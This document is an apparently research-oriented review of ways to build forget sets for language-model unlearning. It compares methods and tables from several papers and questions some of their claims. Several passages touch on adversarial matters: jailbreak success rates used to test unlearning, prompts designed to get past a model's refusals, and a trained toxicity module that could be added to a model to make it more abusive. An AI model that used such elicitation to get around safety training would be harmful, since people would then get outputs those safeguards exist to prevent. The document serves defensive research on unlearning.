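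Automatic scoring also spares people from labelling thousands of responses, but somebody should still read a sample, because automatic scorers are less reliable on text written by language models. When Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their own judgments, the two agreed on 88% of documents from the web but only 80% of texts written by GPT-2. Kirk and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to harmful text can cause vicarious trauma. They add that material such as terrorist content probably needs further safeguards, and instructions for making weapons presumably do too.

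In the impact statement of their paper on INSTINCT, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious party could use the search method to produce harmful instructions, because it only maximises performance on whatever task it is given. They suggest adding harmfulness as an objective or constraint. That would work for most uses of prompt search, but here the score has to reward harmful output, so protection has to come from restricting who can see the prompts, the data and the forget module.

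How strict this needs to be depends on the target. The winning toxicity instructions are plain requests that anyone could think of, so publishing them reveals little. A prompt that reliably got a widely used model to produce weapon-making instructions would be dangerous even without the model's output.

The collected text can also be used to train a model to be more abusive. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web text, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 rose from 48% to 77%. A forget module has already been trained in this way, so someone who obtained it could add it to the model instead of subtracting it, and would probably get a more abusive model with no further work. Deleting the module and the data after unlearning would remove this risk, but then nobody could check what the forget set had covered.

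## Whether unlearning on the collected data works better

Collecting a model's own text is worthwhile only if unlearning with it works better than unlearning with data from elsewhere. Xie and colleagues tested this on toxicity, code and name recognition. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their full method removed more of the target than every other method they tried. But the full method also repairs the model after unlearning, while the version with external data did not. When only the data differed, using the model's own text helped clearly with toxicity and a little with names, and apparently did not help with code.

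### The release stage

After subtracting the first forget module, the developer adds a retain module to repair the damage. The repair usually brings back some of the target, so the developer then subtracts another forget module, and can repeat this cycle. The developer trains each new module on the model that the previous step produced. After $t$ cycles the weights are

$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\,\Delta\Phi^{(0)}_{\text{forget}} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(\lambda_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{retain}} - \mu_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{forget}}\Big)$$

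where $\Phi_0$ stands for the original weights, each $\Delta\Phi$ is the change that one module makes, and $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much of it to subtract or add.

To choose these multiples, Xie and colleagues use a score $s$ for the target behaviour and a score $u$ for the abilities to keep. A subtraction has to meet one of two conditions:

$$s_i \le 0.1\,s_{i-1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_{i-1}-s_i > u_{i-1}-u_i$$

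It must remove at least 90% of the target, or remove more of the target than of other abilities. An addition must bring the other abilities to at least 95% of their level at the start of the cycle, $u_i \ge 0.95\,u_{i-1}$.

The code task took one cycle. Its retain set was the training split of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because earlier research had found that coding and math activate overlapping neurons.

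| Step | Multiple | MBPP (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.659 | 0.744 |
| Subtract forget module | 4 | 0.053 | 0.596 |
| Add retain module | 1 | 0.106 | 0.682 |
| Subtract second forget module | 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.651 |

The first subtraction removed 92% of the coding score but also a fifth of the mathematics score. The retain module restored more than half of the lost mathematics score and doubled the remaining coding score. The last subtraction removed nearly all of what remained of the coding score and lowered the mathematics score by 0.03.

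The final mathematics score is 87% of the original, so this run failed the 95% rule if the rule refers to the original model. If it refers to the model just after the first subtraction, even a repair that recovered nothing would have passed.

The 90% rule is also less strict than it sounds. In the toxicity task, the first subtraction reduced the toxicity score by only 53%, so it must have passed on the second condition. That condition requires both scores to be on a common scale, but here it compared a 0.39 fall in toxicity score with a 0.60 rise in perplexity. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they still chose the multiples by trial and error over several runs. The exact threshold may not matter much, though. When they aimed for 60% rather than 90% forgetting per step on the code task, the model reached a similar result after more steps.

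Adding and subtracting modules works best if the two kinds of module change different parts of the model. Xie and colleagues compared the eight main directions in which each module changes a layer and found average similarities between 0.040 and 0.048. They say this measure runs from 0 to 1, but the overlap is small even though their formula cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35, with eight directions.

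Even so, the modules interfere with each other. Name recognition took three cycles, and after the third subtraction the F1 score for persons fell to 0.031. The next retain module, which Xie and colleagues trained only on the other entity types, raised it to 0.321. The model had evidently not lost the ability to recognise people, since training on related tasks restored so much of it. The experiment ended with a final subtraction, which lowered the score to 0.143.

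### Results of the full method

Xie and colleagues compared the full method with five others. DPO trains a model to prefer some responses over others. CMD, which they used only for toxicity, trains a model on synthetic examples of rewriting toxic context and continuing from the clean version. Ext-Sub tries to separate general ability from the unwanted behaviour before subtracting a module. The other two are RMU and a single subtraction of a forget module trained on external data.

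In the table, toxicity is the highest Perspective score among 25 short continuations of each prompt, averaged over challenging prompts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so lower is better. "Other F1" is the average F1 for the four entity types to keep.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Person F1 | Other F1 | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.731 | 7.21 | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.693 | 0.744 |
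| DPO | 0.687 | 8.96 | 0.414 | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.745 |
| RMU | 0.701 | 7.21 | 0.345 | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.746 |
| CMD | 0.657 | 8.65 | – | – | – | – |
| Ext-Sub | 0.445 | 7.86 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.066 | 0.553 |
| External-data module | 0.448 | 10.41 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.019 | 0.652 |
| Reveal and Release | **0.305** | 7.55 | **0.143** | 0.493 | **0.003** | 0.651 |

Reveal and Release has the lowest score on all three targets. It did best on names, where it removed most of the target and slightly improved results on the other entity types. On less challenging toxicity prompts, it reduced the score from 0.299 to 0.184, about the same as Ext-Sub's 0.174.

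These numbers don't support two of the paper's claims. Xie and colleagues write that their method's perplexity is substantially lower than that of all other baselines. RMU's is lower, although RMU left the model almost as toxic as before. They also describe their GSM8K score as comparable to the best baseline's, but it only matches the external-data module's and is well below those of RMU and DPO. DPO removed no coding ability, but RMU removed 70% of it without any loss in mathematics, so a developer who cared a lot about mathematics might prefer RMU.

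On code, the external-data module scores almost the same as the full method. The coding scores are consistent with a test of 378 tasks, which would mean that one model still solved seven tasks and the other solved one. Their mathematics scores are practically identical.

The measures of what the model kept also somewhat favour the full method, because its retain modules train the same abilities that the tests measure. These are solving GSM8K problems in the code task and handling the other four entity types in the names task. In the toxicity task, adding the retain module lowered perplexity to 6.87, below the original model's, so the retain data probably resembled the Wikipedia text in the test. These measures don't show how well the model kept abilities that no retain module trained, such as translation.

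Xie and colleagues repeated the three tasks on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and got similar results. Toxicity fell from 0.846 to 0.419, while perplexity rose from 5.03 to 5.66. Person F1 fell from 0.377 to 0.032, and the average for the other types rose from 0.276 to 0.306. The coding score fell from 0.526 to zero, while the mathematics score rose from 0.376 to 0.441, presumably because the retain module had taught the model some mathematics.

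The replication is weaker evidence about the data. With external data, the toxicity module raised perplexity to 132 and the name module reduced all five F1 scores to zero. Both models were broken, which smaller multiples of the modules might have avoided.

### Comparisons that change only the data

To isolate the effect of the data, Xie and colleagues subtracted one forget module from the original Llama model and left out the repair. They adjusted the multiples until the models had forgotten roughly the same amount, then compared what the models retained. They did this for toxicity and names but not for code. For code, their other results include a single subtraction with each kind of data, shown in the last two rows of the table.

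| Task | Forget data | Target score | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | External | 0.325 | Perplexity 10.40 |
| Toxicity | Internal, CivilComments inputs | 0.338 | Perplexity 9.62 |
| Toxicity | Internal, RealToxicityPrompts inputs | 0.342 | Perplexity 7.81 |
| Names | External | 0.248 | Average F1 0.228 |
| Names | Internal | 0.247 | Average F1 0.280 |
| Code | External | 0.019 | GSM8K 0.652 |
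| Code | Internal | 0.053 | GSM8K 0.596 |

The toxicity result is the best evidence for internal data. With the same inputs from RealToxicityPrompts, perplexity rose by 8% when the model had written the responses and by 44% when they came from the dataset. The small difference in toxicity is unlikely to explain this gap.

The choice of inputs also mattered a lot. With inputs from CivilComments, internal data raised perplexity by 33%, not much less than external data did. The toxicity test also uses RealToxicityPrompts, so a module trained on inputs from the same source may have needed a smaller multiple. Someone who has to guess which inputs bring out a behaviour might see much less benefit than the headline comparison suggests.

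The external-data module's toxicity is also reported inconsistently, as 0.448 in the main results and 0.325 here, at almost the same perplexity. If the lower figure is right, the full method's advantage in toxicity shrinks from 0.143 to 0.020, though its advantage in perplexity remains. Another problem is that the original continuations in RealToxicityPrompts are often harmless, whereas the model was instructed to be toxic when it wrote its responses. The internal data may have worked better because they were more toxic, regardless of who wrote them. Equally toxic text from people or another model would have been a fairer comparison.

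The comparison is cleaner for names because the passages were the same and only the labels differed. The advantage is modest. Both modules lowered the average well below the original 0.464. The retain modules and later subtractions raised the internal-data model's average from 0.280 to 0.493, so the rest of the procedure helped the other entity types about four times as much as the choice of data did.

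On code, subtracting the external-data module removed more coding ability and preserved more mathematical ability than subtracting the internal-data module. Subtracting more of the internal-data module would probably have removed more coding ability but also reduced mathematical ability further, and subtracting less would have had the opposite effect, so a different multiple is unlikely to reverse this result. The difference in coding could be noise, because the original model's score differs by as much between the two sets of results. The difference in mathematics is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. However, each module was tested in only one run, and Xie and colleagues did not set up the runs as a comparison.

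### A possible reason for the difference between tasks

Kim and colleagues would expect internal data to do less damage because it contains little that the model never learned. There may be another reason, which would also help to explain the result for code. If a model writes a response $y$ to an input $x$ and then trains on that same pair, the average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0$$

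The sum is always 1. Individual responses move the weights in various directions, but these changes cancel out on average, so the module learns almost nothing systematic.

If the model writes the responses under an instruction to be insulting, and the developer leaves that instruction out of the training examples, the module learns how the model's insulting writing differs from its ordinary writing. Grammar and general vocabulary are much the same in both, so the module learns little about them, and subtracting it should leave them mostly intact. A module trained on human-written text would also learn how that text differs from the model's ordinary writing in style and subject.

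This would fit the toxicity result. On code, the instructions the search found barely affected the task, so the model's programs were probably close to what it would have written without them. The module would have had little to learn except noise. This explanation is speculative, and Xie and colleagues do not report whether they kept the instruction in the training examples. A developer could test it by training one module with the instruction and one without.

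### No test of the search itself

None of these experiments shows that the bandit search helped. The name task didn't use it. For toxicity and code, Xie and colleagues did not compare the search with a hand-written instruction, a randomly chosen soft prompt or no instruction while keeping everything else the same. The gains over external data could therefore come entirely from having the model write the text.

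For toxicity, this seems quite likely, since the search ended with a plain request that anyone could have typed at the start. The missing experiment would have taken little compute compared with the search. It would have been to give the model the same inputs with a one-line request, train a forget module on the responses, and compare perplexity at equal toxicity.

### Other research on a model's own text

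Other researchers have also found a model's own text useful for unlearning, without using a bandit to collect it. Xu and colleagues, who gave the theoretical argument for self-written forget sets, used seed topics and adversarial prompts to get the target model to write about a subject. On Harry Potter, their forget set was half the size of those from earlier methods but more relevant and more varied, and they report better forgetting and less damage.

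Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, went much further and tried to remove everything except one chosen field, such as medicine. Their method minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term lowers the probability of whatever the model tends to write, which pushes its predictions towards uniform noise. The second is the ordinary training loss on text from the field to keep. They get the forget text by having the model generate a 64-token user message and then answer it, without giving it a subject.

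They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. In one set, 52.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded against the original model. Ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples reduced this to 21.0%, and Exclusive Unlearning reduced it to zero. Much of that difference must come from Exclusive Unlearning making the model forget far more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

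Sasaki and colleagues ran a closer test by replacing the model's own text with text from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed collection, while keeping the training the same. The model's own text produced the most forgetting, but it was also in question-and-answer form, like the test prompts, which may explain part of the advantage.

They also varied how the model generated the text. When sampling stuck to the most probable words, 21.6% of jailbreaks in a second set still succeeded, compared with 0.3% under the usual settings. Very noisy sampling also did worse than the usual settings. Shortening the invented user messages from 64 tokens to 16 raised the jailbreak success rate to 39.9%, while shortening the answers to 16 made no real difference. This supports collecting varied data, but suggests that varied questions matter more than long answers. The search in Reveal and Release keeps its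 questions fixed and varies only the instruction.

Exclusive Unlearning can severely damage abilities outside the domain it keeps. One 7-billion-parameter model that kept only medicine fell from 0.713 to 0.004 on GSM8K, a math benchmark. The forgetting was also shallow, because fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions brought the success rate of attacks back to about 40%.

Internal data can also supplement an existing forget set. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample the model's most confident answers to each forget question and unlearn them along with the original answer. They do this because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely, often paraphrases of the original. For example, after NPO, a model that was supposed to forget that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English answered,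 "She mainly writes in English."

The improvement was small. On a TOFU score that combines forgetting with retained ability, adding the model's answers raised gradient ascent with a retain term from 0.50 to 0.52 and a weighted version of gradient ascent from 0.52 to 0.54. NPO stayed at 0.63. With Li and colleagues' own loss, the gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 across three model sizes and three forget-set sizes. In their tuning runs, the best setting gave 60% of the weight to the model's answers and 40% to the original ones. If a developer already has good forget data, it seems better to add the model's answers to it than to replace it.

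Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, train a model towards some of its own answers instead of away from them. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, samples several answers to each forget question, picks one, favouring those that differ most from the model's original answer, then trains on it and repeats.

Suppose a model asked for the name of Harry Potter's owl answers "Hedwig" 90% of the time, for a reward of 0, and "No idea" 10% of the time, for a reward of 1. If each round samples many answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, the share of "No idea" rises to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 94% after five. The method never needs the correct answer, but someone has to supply the question, and the model must already give a better answer occasionally.

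Scholten and colleagues tested Partial Model Collapse on TOFU with three models of up to 12 billion parameters. It balanced forgetting against retained ability better than all the methods they compared it with. The unlearned models replied with refusals, invented facts or gibberish. Whether further training would bring the knowledge back is an open question.

These results do not show that internal data make a better forget set, because the method never pushes the model away from its own text. They point to a risk in methods that push a model away from a target. A model that must forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. Scholten and colleagues found that NPO often made words from the forget set much less likely in unrelated Wikipedia text, while their own method had no such systematic effect. NPO also made some correct answers so unlikely that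 a person could identify them by picking the least likely option in a multiple-choice question. Subtracting a forget module also pushes the model away from a target, but Xie and colleagues did not test for either side effect.

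## How searched prompts compare with hand-written ones

Xie and colleagues did not test their bandit search against a hand-written instruction, and no other published study seems to have compared the two on the same unlearning target. The available evidence is indirect. Researchers have compared searched prompts with hand-written ones on ordinary tasks, and simple prompts with more elaborate questioning as sources of forget data.

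A hand-written approach can involve thousands of prompts. Most of the methods in this section use templates that somebody wrote once and fill them with new names and topics. Unlike a bandit search, they don't use a score to choose the wording.

### A searched phrase against a famous one

Many people add "Let's think step by step" to a question to get a model to write out its reasoning. Lin and colleagues used INSTINCT to search for better phrases and tested them on three sets of math problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

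| Test | "Let's think step by step" | Phrase found by INSTINCT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.718 | 0.745 |
| AQuA | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| SVAMP | 0.763 | 0.810 |

Searched prompts scored higher in all three comparisons, but by only two to five percentage points. AQuA has 254 test questions, so the gain there was about six more correct answers. The search also tried many phrases against a single hand-written one, so someone who tried a few dozen phrases by hand on the same examples might have closed the gap.

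Mathematics also suits a search unusually well because every problem has a known answer, which someone collecting forget data often lacks.

### Writing a textbook about a subject

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, generated forget sets from nothing but the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". Their simplest version was a plain request to GPT-4o-mini to list key facts about it. Their main method has the same model write a textbook in three steps:

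1. It divides the subject into 10 subdomains.
2. For each subdomain it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which makes 800 bullet points.
3. It writes five short chapters on each bullet point.

Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as external forget data.

They compared the textbooks with three other kinds of forget set on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the unlearning methods RMU, representation rerouting (RR) and erasure of language memory (ELM). Their score adds half the percentage fall in accuracy on the target to half the percentage change in general ability. A model that lost 60% of its biosecurity accuracy and 10% of its general ability would get 30 − 5 = 25. The table gives the average over the six combinations of model and method.

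| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-curated | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Web text filtered by GPT-4o-mini | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Plain request for key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |

Zhu and colleagues call their textbooks comparable to the expert sets, which is fair for cybersecurity but generous for biosecurity. The textbook's lead in cybersecurity depends on one run, in which unlearning with the expert set nearly destroyed Mistral's ability to do mathematics. Without that run, the expert set would lead 17.6 to 16.8.

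The plain request was unreliable. With RMU, it produced the best result for cybersecurity on Mistral, but for biosecurity on Llama-3, the model's accuracy was 71% both before and after unlearning.

The textbook method's extra steps, which add subdomains, audiences and bullet points, made the text more varied and usually more useful. When Zhu and colleagues asked for chapters without these steps, the score fell from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for the Harry Potter novels, but hardly changed for cybersecurity. A fixed outline can therefore supply some useful variety without search.

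Excerpts from the Harry Potter novels scored 15.9 as a forget set, well below the textbook. The test used multiple-choice questions about the story, and a textbook presumably states the relevant facts more directly than the novels do.

Zhu and colleagues also had the two target models write their own textbooks and tested the textbooks with RR. Mistral's were as good as GPT-4o-mini's or better, but Llama-3 did worse with its own biosecurity textbook than with GPT-4o-mini's.

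### BiForget

BiForget, the method of Xu and colleagues, always has the target model write the forget set. For a whole subject it works as follows:

1. The target model lists topics within the subject, such as concepts or characters.
2. Fixed templates ask it about each topic, for example why the topic matters. Several sampling temperatures make the answers more varied, and a filter removes text that is off the subject.
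3. The questioning stops when new text barely changes the average distance between the embeddings of the samples.
4. Two further sets of prompts look for material that ordinary questions miss. One tries to get past the model's refusals. The other has the model write questions and answers, and keeps those it finds unusually predictable, which may be a sign of memorisation.

GPT-5 wrote the templates once, and the target model was used for everything else. The search uses a diversity measure, as Reveal and Release does, but only to decide when to stop, not what to ask next.

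Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare BiForget with expert-curated sets and with textbooks. The first two score columns show accuracy on the WMDP questions, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge. OBLIVIATE is an earlier unlearning method from the same group.

| Unlearning method | Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
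| None | – | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| RMU | Expert | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| RMU | Textbook | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| RMU | BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |
| ELM | Expert | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
| ELM | Textbook | 60.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| ELM | BiForget | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 |
| OBLIVIATE | Expert | 32.1 | 25.7 | 61.7 |
| OBLIVIATE | Textbook | 59.2 | 28.0 | 57.5 |
| BiForget with OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 24.4 | 26.5 | 61.0 |

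On biosecurity, BiForget removed more knowledge than the expert set with all three methods, using less than half as much text. On cybersecurity, it removed less than the expert set with all three, by between 1 and 7 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak knowledge of the field, but a model that knows less also has less knowledge to remove. Perhaps Llama-3 could recognise some correct answers about cybersecurity in a multiple-choice test but could not produce them on its own.

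The textbooks did much worse here than Zhu and colleagues' conclusion suggests. With ELM and OBLIVIATE they left most of the biosecurity knowledge in place, and with RMU they lowered the model's MMLU score by 19 points. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Zhu and colleagues' own results for Llama-3 were weak too. With RMU, their biosecurity textbook left accuracy at 49%, compared with 28% for the expert set.

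With ELM, however, the two teams got opposite results using the same model and similar settings. Zhu and colleagues measured 45% for the textbook and 57% for the expert set, while Xu and colleagues measured 60% and 32%. The ranking of forget sets can evidently change with details of the unlearning run, so small differences between the sets aren't very reliable.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the target model writes text closer to the subject than other models do. On Harry Potter, the target's text was 14.9 from the subject on their distance scale, compared with 18.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-14B. This fits their theory, though the target here had been specially exposed to the books.

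The evidence for the adversarial prompts is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues measured privacy leakage, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the books. A score near zero means an attacker can guess whether a text was in the training data about equally well with either model. A negative score means the unlearned model still shows signs of having been trained on the text. The score was −15.1 with both sets of extra prompts and −24.5 without them.

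But this test used plain gradient ascent, which had left the model with a score of zero on the text it should keep. With the three methods that preserved some ability, the BiForget set led to slightly more leakage than the novels themselves. It preserved more ability, however, scoring up to 20.8 points compared with 14.5 for the novels, although a retrained model scored 74.5. The extra prompts may find material that ordinary questions miss, but these results do not show that finding it makes a usable model safer.

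### Asking a model to confess

When the unlearning target is a person, the simplest approach is the single pass of prompting that Jin and colleagues proposed for RWKU. The benchmark's targets are among the people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and models contain so much information about them that one pass can elicit plenty of it.

Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to 20 fictional authors from TOFU and got 200 question-and-answer pairs for each. Many of the questions were open-ended, such as how an author's writing style had evolved. A model that has learned only a few facts about an author would have to make something up to answer such a question.

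Their own method, CONFS, tries to get down to individual facts. It has five steps:

1. Confession. The target model receives a name and a request to recall everything it remembers, including less common details, without making anything up. It answers five times.
2. Splitting. GPT-4o turns each claim into a person, an attribute and a value, and divides claims that contain several facts. "B.S. in Economics from the Wharton School" becomes separate facts about the degree, the field and the school.
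3. Follow-up questions. If a value has details of its own, the target model gets another question. For a book, this might be the year of publication. The model can answer "UNKNOWN", which ends that line of questioning.
4. Question writing. GPT-4o turns the facts into questions with short answers.
5. Consistency check. The target model answers each question five more times, and a smaller model estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict the original one. If the average is 0.7 or more, the pair is discarded.

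This threshold is lenient. If three of the five new answers flatly contradict the original, the average is about 0.6 and the pair stays in.

Kim and colleagues had planted the facts, so they could check each forget set against them. In the table, recall is the share of the 400 planted facts that the set contains, precision is the share of the set that matches a planted fact, and F1 combines the two. Free recall is a single request for questions and answers about the person.

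| Forget set | Pairs | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.123 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.195 |
| CONFS without steps 3 and 5 | 634 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| CONFS without step 5 | 757 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.283 |
| Full CONFS | 300 | 0.378 | 0.430 | 0.402 |

The RWKU-style set was 13 times as large as the final CONFS set but contained fewer than half as many of the planted facts. The consistency check improved CONFS the most. It removed 457 pairs, and judging by the precision figures, only about 43 of them matched a planted fact. A stricter threshold of 0.5 raised precision to 0.464 but lowered recall to 0.349, so the exact setting matters little.

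Even the full method recovered well under half of the planted facts, and more than half of its content was not in the planted set. Strict grading accounts for some of this. For example, one planted answer gave an author's full name and his birthplace, Dhaka in Bangladesh. CONFS had one pair with the city and another with the country, and the grader gave credit for neither. For more than half of the facts counted as missing, at least part of the answer was present.

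The remaining errors probably include inventions that the model repeats. A consistency check cannot catch these, but they belong in the forget set anyway.

The next table shows the results of Kim and colleagues unlearning each set with gradient ascent. Probability is the average probability the model gives to the correct answer, and overlap is the share of the correct answer's wording that appears in the model's answer.

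| Forget set | Target authors: probability | Other authors: probability | Target authors: overlap | Other authors: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| Planted pairs | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.542 | 0.566 |
| Free recall | 0.540 | 0.527 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| RWKU-style | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.592 | 0.380 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.374 | 0.847 |

Only CONFS removed much more about the target authors than about the other authors. With free recall and the RWKU-style set, the model forgot the other authors at least as thoroughly as the target authors.

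A better match with the model's knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the planted pairs matched it perfectly but were hardly more selective than the worst sets. The planted answers are full sentences, while CONFS answers are often a word or two, so unlearning with CONFS may do less damage to ordinary writing. The size of each set may also matter. Kim and colleagues kept the benchmark's default settings, and if each run made the same number of passes over its data, the RWKU-style run updated the weights about 13 times as often as the CONFS run.

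The advantage was smaller when the objective included a retain term. Target probability was then 0.521 with CONFS and 0.633 with the RWKU-style set, while the probabilities for other authors were almost equal, at 0.781 and 0.768.

With NPO, the consistency check raised the probability for other authors from 0.499 to 0.681, but the target probability fell only to 0.443, compared with 0.359 without the check. The check protects other knowledge partly by making the forget set smaller.

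For famous people, CONFS worked about as well as the benchmark's forget set under gradient ascent. Kim and colleagues unlearned ten RWKU targets one at a time, and the average score on questions about them fell from 0.521 to 0.060 with CONFS and to 0.065 with the benchmark's set. When they trained the model to refuse instead, CONFS did better, with a score of 0.368 compared with 0.525 for the benchmark's set, but it also slightly lowered scores on related subjects. Careful questioning seems to help most with people the model knows little about, and most requests to delete personal data will come from such people.

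CONFS takes about four minutes per person, less than half the time of the unlearning run that follows. It normally sends the information it extracts from the model to GPT-4o, which a person who wants privacy might not accept. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, which a developer can run locally, lowered F1 only from 0.402 to 0.382.

### Following a model's associations

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, also start from a name, but they use each answer to decide what to ask about next. Their method, MAGE, puts the same question about a person to the target model ten times and records the people, works and events in its answers. The strength of an item $v$ is the share of the $N$ answers that mention it:

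$$s(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v \text{ appears in answer } i]$$

If six of ten answers about Taylor Swift mention "Blank Space", that item has a strength of 0.6. MAGE drops items below 0.2 for famous people and below 0.3 for TOFU authors. It then prompts the model about the person together with each remaining item, and repeats this for two or three steps. This produces a network in which each link has a weight $w$ based on how often answers about one item mention another.

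MAGE next takes random walks through this network, starting from the person. The chance of going from item $u$ to item $v$ is proportional to

$$w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{visits}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the value Li and colleagues used, two earlier visits reduce an item's weight from 0.6 to 0.2, so an unvisited item with weight 0.3 becomes more likely to be chosen. MAGE trades off strong options against unfamiliar ones, much as a bandit algorithm does, but it explores facts instead of instructions and needs no relevance score.

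For each link along a walk, the model writes a question whose answer is the person's name, such as "Which artist released 'Blank Space' in 2014?" It also writes questions about related people, such as Ed Sheeran, and these can serve as a retain set.

Li and colleagues compared MAGE with direct questioning, in which the model writes questions and answers about a person and keeps the ones it can verify. They used the same number of training steps for both, which is fairer than training longer on larger sets. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.678 for how much it revealed about eight famous people. Gradient ascent lowered this score to 0.537 with MAGE, but only to 0.675 with direct questioning. NPO lowered it to 0.330 with MAGE, but did not lower it with direct questioning, where the score was 0.684.

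MAGE also did better than two sets that GPT models wrote from Wikipedia, which scored 0.596 and 0.570 with gradient ascent. One of these is called RWKU, but it is a different kind of set from the RWKU-style one that Kim and colleagues had their target model write.

The stronger forgetting also did a lot of damage to other knowledge. After NPO with MAGE, the score on related subjects fell from 0.690 to 0.404, and the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.406 to 0.166. Li and colleagues describe overall utility as preserved, which is hard to reconcile with a TriviaQA score that fell by more than half. Direct questioning did no such damage, but it also produced almost no forgetting.

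For TOFU authors, MAGE recovered a birth year, an award and book titles that direct questioning missed, but it missed the jobs of an author's parents, which direct questioning recovered. Neither found the author's gender. MAGE moves from one named thing to another, so it will tend to overlook facts that involve no names.

### Does it matter if the facts are false?

Li and colleagues also tested how much invented material harms a forget set. They had GPT-4 label each of MAGE's questions and answers as correct or incorrect, then built forget sets in which 0% to 100% of the items were correct. The results of gradient ascent barely changed. This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that facts the model had never learned made unlearning less precise.

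The two experiments varied different things. In the MAGE experiment, GPT-4 judged whether a statement was true, not whether the target model had learned it. A model can consistently repeat a false claim about a famous person, and MAGE had already dropped items that appeared in fewer than two of ten answers. Kim and colleagues instead added facts that they knew the model had never seen.

The format of MAGE's questions probably matters too. Every answer is the person's name, and gradient ascent acts only on the answer. Training on a question that wrongly credits Taylor Swift with somebody else's song still lowers the probability of the words "Taylor Swift", which the model knows well. In the TOFU experiment, by contrast, the answers were the invented facts themselves.

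If this is right, a consistency check is most useful when the answers are facts, as in CONFS, and less useful when they are always the same name. Questions that always have the same name as the answer could also miss some of what the model knows, because a model that no longer names Taylor Swift when asked about a song might still list her songs when asked about her.

### Unlearning from questions alone

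In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) want companies to be able to delete someone's data as soon as that person asks, instead of keeping it until the next round of unlearning. In its original form, their method, Reload, requires a company to have saved the gradient of the loss on all its training data. The company then subtracts the gradient on the retained data to get the gradient on the deleted data.

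This is impractical for large language models, so another version uses prompts. It needs questions about the target and a small sample of text to keep, called the repair set. The model answers the questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku turns each answer into a fuller instruction meant to draw out everything the model knows on the subject. The model responds to these instructions, and the developer takes one step of gradient ascent on the responses.

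The next step resets some of the weights. For each weight $k$, the method calculates

$$KV_k = \frac{|\nabla_k L_{\text{responses}}| + \epsilon}{|\nabla_k L_{\text{repair}}| + \epsilon}$$

where $\nabla_k L$ is the gradient of the loss for that weight and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A low value suggests that the weight already fits the responses well compared with the repair set. The method gives the weights with the lowest values new starting values and then trains the model on the repair set.

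Newatia and colleagues removed two of the TOFU authors (1%) in eight minutes on one graphics card. The resulting model was not statistically distinguishable from one trained without them (p = 0.40), and its other abilities improved slightly. When they removed 5% or 10% of the authors, the model forgot them but did not recover its other abilities.

They suggest that the method fails when questions outnumber repair samples, and they had at most 195 samples. But 5% of TOFU is 10 authors with 20 questions each, so there were only 200 questions if every one served as a prompt. A shortage of five samples seems too small to explain the failure, so the method may need many more repair samples than questions.

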